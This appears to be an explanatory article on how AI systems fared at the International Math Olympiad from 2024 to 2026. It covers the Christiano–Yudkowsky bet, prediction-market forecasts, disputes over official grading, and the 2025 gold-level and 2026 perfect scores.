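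Problem 3 starts from any finite list of positive whole numbers. Each further term is the number of times the previous term has appeared so far. Starting from 1, the sequence runs 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1 and so on, with every second term equal to 1. Contestants had to prove that, whatever the starting list, either the terms in odd positions or those in even positions eventually repeat in a cycle. Eight of them got full marks.

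Problem 6 was slightly harder, judging by the number of contestants who solved it. Christiano might have picked it if he had chosen after seeing the problems, but AlphaProof would still have missed the time limit by days.

The rule does seem to have captured what is hard for machines. On the past IMO problems, AlphaProof with test-time reinforcement learning solved 73% in algebra and 76% in number theory, but only 20% in combinatorics. AlphaProof could apply the two equations in Problem 6 repeatedly, but it had no obvious place to start on Problem 3, which describes a counting process.

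### How the forecasts moved

The probability on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* rose by 20 percentage points after an online article, since retracted, reported that DeepMind had reached silver level. It rose by another 30 points when DeepMind announced the result, and soon afterwards it was about 69%. Yudkowsky stood to gain 1 bit from his bet with Christiano if an AI won gold and to lose 0.13 bit if none did, so at 69% his expected gain was about 0.65 bit.

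A price of 69% was high for a technique that had just earned seven points within the time limit. Christiano estimated that a prover with AlphaProof's strengths would have only a 10 to 20% chance of gold in a typical year, even if it were fast enough. The traders must have expected considerable progress by July 2025, from AlphaProof or another system.

General language models soon became a second candidate. One trader thought OpenAI's new reasoning models, which spend longer on harder questions, suggested that AI might not need specialised training for competition mathematics. In January 2025 traders argued about whether such a model could settle the market by scoring gold on the 2024 problems. One thought it might if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen the problems. Another replied in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the bet was about an AI made before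 the olympiad it was tested on. Part of the price therefore reflected guesses about how Christiano and Yudkowsky would interpret the terms of their bet.

The probability was just as high in a market with stricter wording. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered only the 2025 olympiad, required the AI to keep to human time limits and gave its makers a month to report the result. It stood at 77% at the end of January.

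The market on an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 reached 82% in late May, then fell to 45% by 12 July, three days before the contest. Traders doubted that AI could handle combinatorics or keep to the 4.5-hour limit, and some suspected that AlphaProof had been lucky with Problem 6. These doubts applied from the start, so they do not explain the fall. Christiano wrote in 2025 that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

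Metaculus forecasts moved less over the same year, although they concerned different events. In October 2024, the median date for an open-source AI to win gold was July 2026, with a quarter of the probability before March 2025 and a quarter after October 2028. The median had been 2039 in 2021, but AlphaProof was a closed system and can account for only part of that change. By early July 2025 the median had moved by a few weeks at most, to 21 June 2026, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). The date for a publicly available language model was 10 January 2026.

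Burnham was more confident than the Manifold traders on the eve of the contest. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold in 2025, provided that DeepMind released a result. Much of the gap probably comes from the time limit, which the market required and Burnham considered unimportant. He cared about whether an AI could solve the problems at all, because engineers can usually make a working system faster.

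Burnham also expected to learn little from a gold. Almost all of his 70% came from the chance that AlphaProof would grind through five or six suitable problems, as it had with Problem 6 in 2024. The organisers' guide for graders has seven solutions to that problem, and none resembles AlphaProof's long analysis of cases. Burnham thought most mathematicians would consider such reasoning a dead end for interesting problems. He thought the 2024 Problems 3 and 5 required real creativity, and he gave AlphaProof a 5% chance of showing any in 2025.

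Gowers had been more impressed, praising a "non-obvious construction" in DeepMind's announcement and calling it "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Burnham's argument is persuasive about Problem 6 but relies heavily on that one proof. Burnham found the solution to Problem 2 reasonably human-like, though he did not think it needed much creativity.

### The dispute about research mathematics

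On the day of the announcement, a forum member asked whether AlphaProof could already help with research, and Buzzard said no. He called the IMO "child's play" compared with research, where an advance can take months or years. His main reason was that olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined list of techniques, which never includes calculus or group theory. A further obstacle in his own area of number theory was that Lean lacked the definitions needed even to state the interesting conjectures.

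Gowers had told the New York Times that if DeepMind could solve at least some hard IMO problems, a useful research tool "can't be all that far away". Buzzard suggested that he and Gowers might disagree because they worked in different fields. Gowers had recently helped prove a conjecture that was easy to state in Lean.

Kim Morrison thought AI was much closer to being useful in research than Buzzard did. A mathematician working on a large problem often thinks of a smaller statement that would help if it were true, then spends a long time finding out whether it is. A machine that could sometimes prove such a statement would save much of that time, even if nobody could understand the proof. Another forum member added that it would help to learn quickly that such a statement is false. This modest use doesn't require the AI to have ideas of its own, but the problem must be expressible in Lean,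 so AI of this kind would have been of little use to Buzzard at the time.

The participants then looked for a test that would settle the question. Buzzard admitted that he might never be satisfied. He could complain that an AI had seen the proof if it proved a known result, or that it had seen the techniques if it solved a new olympiad problem. The alternative was a contest to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which could already be stated using Lean's library, but "everyone knows this is ridiculous". Will Sawin proposed a middle course, a list of 573 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, many easy enough that people regularly solved one. Myers did not expect AI to solve any of them yet, except perhaps a few whose simple solutions people had missed. He wanted to see which known facts about the problems an AI would rediscover.

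AI was solving open problems by 2026. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that Gowers found OpenAI's solutions to ten problems extraordinarily impressive, but pointed out that the famous results were counterexamples. A single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, whereas a proof of the claim has to cover every case.

Even with that qualification, the ten solved problems suggest that Gowers and Morrison judged how far AI was from doing mathematical research better than Buzzard did. It is less certain whether the olympiad result was good evidence for their view, because OpenAI's AI, not AlphaProof, solved those problems.

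## Gold-level scores in July 2025 and the settling of the bets

The first gold-level scores came from general language models, not from AlphaProof. At the 2025 IMO on Australia's Sunshine Coast, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved Problems 1 to 5. Both scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold.

### Two scores of 35

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google trained this version further on theorem-proving and other multi-step problems. Google also gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on how to approach the IMO.

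OpenAI described its model as less specialised. The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that the model had no tools or internet access (reproduced in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). His colleague Noam Brown added that it was not built for the IMO and could think for hours, whereas OpenAI's earlier o1 model thought for seconds. According to Scientific American (2025), a team of three began the project only a few months before the contest.

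| | DeepMind, 2024 | Google, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | Experimental reasoning model |
| Form of the problems | Formal statements written by people | Official text | Official text |
| Form of the proofs | Lean and a geometry language | Natural language | Natural language |
| Time | 19 seconds for one problem, 2–3 days for each of the others | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Two 4.5-hour sessions |
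| Score | 28 (gold from 29) | 35 (gold from 35) | 35 (gold from 35) |
| Points within the contestants' time limit | 7 | 35 | 35 |
| Graders | Gowers and Myers | IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medallists |

The total rose by only seven points, but the points earned within the time limit rose from 7 to 35.

Neither model solved Problem 6, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The answer is 2,112, though an obvious arrangement uses 4,048. Only six of the 630 contestants got full marks on the problem.

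Some AI systems still wrote formal proofs in 2025. Harmonic, an AI company whose model produces them, solved the same five problems, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). Google was still developing AlphaProof but used only natural language for its announced result. Greg Burnham's 70% forecast of a gold for AlphaProof depended on Google releasing an AlphaProof result, so it was never tested.

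### How official were the marks?

Graders at the IMO are called coordinators. Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, writes in his blog post *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) that they write a marking scheme for each problem before they see any contestant's work. Each country's leader then meets the coordinators to argue for the team's marks, and the coordinators try to apply the same standard to everyone.

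Google said that IMO coordinators had graded its proofs by the criteria they used for students. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and said the graders had found the solutions clear and precise. But the IMO checked only the answers. Dolinar says in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power a company used or whether people helped.

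OpenAI used three former IMO medallists, who each graded every proof and had to agree on the score. The official marking schemes are confidential, so the graders could not be sure they were applying the same standard as the coordinators. Joseph Myers had warned in June 2025 that developers who wanted comparable marks should already have asked the organisers to arrange them. Brown said that OpenAI had declined an IMO invitation to a Lean version of the contest and that the IMO had never offered a natural-language option.

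Even Google's use of the word "official" drew objections. A volunteer who helped set and grade the 2025 problems wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best", because a company that consults a few coordinators has not gone through a process approved by everyone who led the grading. Another coordinator pointed out online that contestants' marks also depend on input from team leaders and discussion among coordinators, and that there were no formal rules for AI participation.

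These objections concern the status of the scores more than the mathematics. Both companies published their proofs, and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, found no logical gaps. Google had better grounds than OpenAI for calling its score official, but readers had to rely on both companies' own accounts of how their models had produced the proofs.

The companies also disagreed about when they should have announced their results. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July at about 6 pm local time, within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Google waited until Monday. Willison's blog post *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, named after Google's announcement, quotes both sides. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the IMO Board had asked all laboratories to wait until experts had verified the results and the students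 had received the acclaim they deserved. Brown replied that a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did.

The two accounts are compatible if the IMO made different requests to different companies. The Express Tribune reports that the IMO asked the companies with IMO-certified results to publish them on 28 July, a week after Google published its own. Hassabis said that Google had received permission to publish.

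The volunteer grader complained that the students had been the center of attention for less than an hour. At the dinner after the ceremony, employees of another AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot.

### Christiano settles the bet

The argument over official marks did not affect Christiano's bet with Yudkowsky. Before the contest, Christiano had posted detailed resolution criteria on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He expected any company that made an attempt to do its own grading, and would accept its conclusion if it looked defensible. His other main conditions were:

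- The AI had to reach the gold threshold with complete solutions, without partial credit.
- It could write formal or natural-language proofs. In natural language, it could draft many proofs but had to submit just one for each problem.
- If people formalized a problem, their version could not make it easier for a human contestant or include an answer that the contestant was supposed to find.
- The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's problems.
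- Its makers had to have written the software, built the computing cluster and chosen the settings before the contest.
- They could not make a hundred full attempts and report the one that succeeded.

The last condition matters because repeated attempts can make a weak system look strong. A system with a 3% chance of gold on each independent attempt would have about a 95% chance of getting gold at least once in a hundred attempts. Christiano did allow a system to divide its computing power among a hundred approaches, as long as an automated rule chose between them, so his criteria allow Deep Think's parallel exploration.

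The 2025 scores met the first condition with no points to spare. An error in any of the five solutions would have left a model with 28 points, too few for gold. Both companies said they had kept to the time limit and worked from the official text. Google's hints and collection of solutions did not break any of the conditions.

Outsiders could not easily check that the companies had stopped changing their systems beforehand. Christiano had decided to give a company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the IMO and there was no clear sign that it had adjusted the system after a failure. OpenAI announced its result three days after the second exam and Google five days after, so both made their attempts within that week.

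The market was at 45% three days before the contest and jumped to about 93% after OpenAI's announcement. One commenter thought the result did not yet meet the standard of the bet, but Christiano confirmed that it did, and the market resolved to "yes". Yudkowsky therefore gained the one bit that he and Christiano had agreed on.

Christiano had also forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Under his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was Problem 6, a combinatorics problem. Neither model solved it, so the forecast resolved as "no".

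Before the contest, Burnham had made a similar forecast for Epoch AI (2025), giving a 5% chance that a language model would either solve Problem 3 or 6 or produce a notably creative solution. Both models solved Problem 3, mainly because it was much easier than a Problem 3 usually is. Chen, who normally feels lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 within 4.5 hours, had written out a full solution about an hour after getting up.

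Overall, the forecasters in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity did no better than Christiano. The domain experts finished about 0.1 bit ahead of him, but the superforecasters finished 1.8 bits behind him and 2.8 bits behind Yudkowsky.

A single question is weak evidence of forecasting skill, but the same pattern appears in a wider set of forecasts. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a score of only 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September.

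### Why similar markets had different prices

Several prediction markets seemed to cover whether an AI would win gold in 2025, but their prices differed widely. A trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* noted that real-money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold stood at 70%. If both had covered the same event and paid in the same currency, anyone could have bought "yes" for 30 on a real-money market and "no" for 30 on Manifold, and collected 100 whatever happened. Manifold uses play money, so traders could not close the gap this way.

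Another trader suspected that the real-money markets were about open-source AI. Under that condition, neither Google's nor OpenAI's result would have counted, because neither company released its model before the contest. The 35 points that settled Christiano's bet as "yes" could not, for the same reason, have settled a question that followed the IMO Grand Challenge's open-source rule, or qualified for the main AIMO Prize. Just before the contest, the median Metaculus date for an open-source gold was still in 2026, which was consistent with a fairly high chance of a closed system succeeding in 2025.

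Even traders who agreed on the rules disagreed about the evidence. In spring 2025, leading language models scored under 5% on the USAMO, the American national olympiad, although they did well on FrontierMath. One trader explained that developers had mostly trained these models on problems with short answers, which a model can get right by taking shortcuts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored about 25% on the USAMO, but another trader wondered how much the improvement meant, because the test took place two weeks after the problems had come out.

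### How much the gold showed

Burnham concluded in August that people had learned little from the gold about what AI could do. He used Chen's difficulty ratings for olympiad problems, on which 50 means "brutal". Problem 1 was rated 5, Problems 4 and 5 were rated 15, Problem 2 was rated 20, Problem 3 was rated 25 and Problem 6 was rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower, as this one did.

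AI had already solved harder problems than the first five. By May 2025, Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and in 2024 AlphaProof had solved Problem 6, rated 40. The 2025 paper had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so the results could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof on hard problems.

Burnham also looked at the proofs and found no new kind of reasoning. One example is Problem 1, which concerns the points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1. These points form a triangle with n points on each side. Contestants had to cover the points with n different lines and find how many of the lines can be "sunny", or parallel to none of the triangle's sides.

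The edge of the triangle has 3n − 3 points, and a line that does not run along a side passes through at most two of them. If none of the n lines runs along a side, they cover at most 2n of these points, which is too few when n is 4 or more. At least one line must therefore run along a side, and removing it leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines. Repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3, where the possible numbers of sunny lines are 0, 1 and 3.

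Chen's reference solution makes the reduction in one sentence, but both models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham suspected that the models lacked the spatial intuition to see that removing a side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind.

Problem 3 was the hardest one they solved, but it can be solved with obvious substitutions. It concerns functions f on the positive integers for which f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a), and the task is to find the smallest c such that f(n) ≤ cn for all such f and every n. Setting b = a shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Further substitutions show that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, if an odd prime r divides f(n), setting a = n and b = r shows that r divides rⁿ − 1, which is impossible, so f(n) is a power of 2. A little more work shows that f(n) ≤ 4n and that the smallest c is 4. Both models used essentially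 this argument, as people do.

For OpenAI, the main advance was that a general model could write such proofs at all. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the thread that announced the result, Wei stressed that olympiad proofs run to several pages and are hard to verify. In many earlier tests, a computer could grade the model's answer by comparing it with the right number. Lean had automatically checked every step of AlphaProof's proofs. The 2025 models had no such check, but each still submitted five complete proofs. The news article *DeepMind and OpenAI models solve maths problems at level of top students* (2025) reports the view that the modest rise in score hid a "big paradigm shift".

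Burnham accepted part of this. He considered the models' reliability a real accomplishment that might matter in other fields where experts can recognise good work but a computer cannot check it. He was right that the contest gave no evidence that the models could solve harder problems, but it did show that language models could solve problems of medium difficulty without formal proofs.

Later work suggests that much of this ability was already present in released models. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang had models repeatedly check and improve their own proofs, and reached gold level with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The results for the first two are more convincing, because GPT-5 came out after the contest and its training data could have included the solutions.

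Chen was impressed by the progress since 2024 but thought comparing people and computers by medals "more distracting than helpful". The 2025 contest had a wide gap in difficulty between Problems 5 and 6, and he wanted to see how models would do on problems in between.

### Perfect scores in 2026

After the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai, the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote each reported that their AI systems had solved all six problems, scoring a perfect 42 points. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched that, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

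The arrangements for companies were clearer than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam, and had to submit solutions within a set time. RedNote said the rules prohibited human help and that the IMO organisers graded its submission.

Huawei entered an agent designed for the contest, which could use tools for symbolic calculation and drawing geometric figures, according to 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*. RedNote's dots-note-3.0 was the lightest model in a new family of language models. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, calls it the first AI model to get a perfect score, while the Chinese article calls Huawei's system the first AI agent to do so.

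Other perfect scores came from tests outside the IMO. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes one. The model wrote four independent solutions to each problem, without tools. Three AI models, two of them Anthropic's, judged each solution against a marking scheme, and all three accepted all 24 solutions. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks.

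Every attempt succeeded, so the result did not depend on picking the best of many. However, Anthropic reran attempts that reached the limit of 256,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes), and one of the 24 solutions came from such a rerun. Because this limit is on length rather than time, the test does not show whether the model would have met the contestants' deadline. The result is good evidence of what the model can do, but it is not an official IMO score.

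The perfect scores included whichever problem Christiano's rule would have picked as the hardest. They came one year after his 4% forecast had expired.

The older open-source condition was also close to being met. RedNote promised to release its model "in the near future", but the Grand Challenge requires release before the contest. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the software company Cline, describes a test of eight models on the 2026 problems, with the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model anyone can download, scored 30 points, one above the gold threshold of 29, at a cost of 12 cents. But Christiano and the Grand Challenge allowed no partial credit, and under that rule the model would have scored at most 28, one point short of gold.
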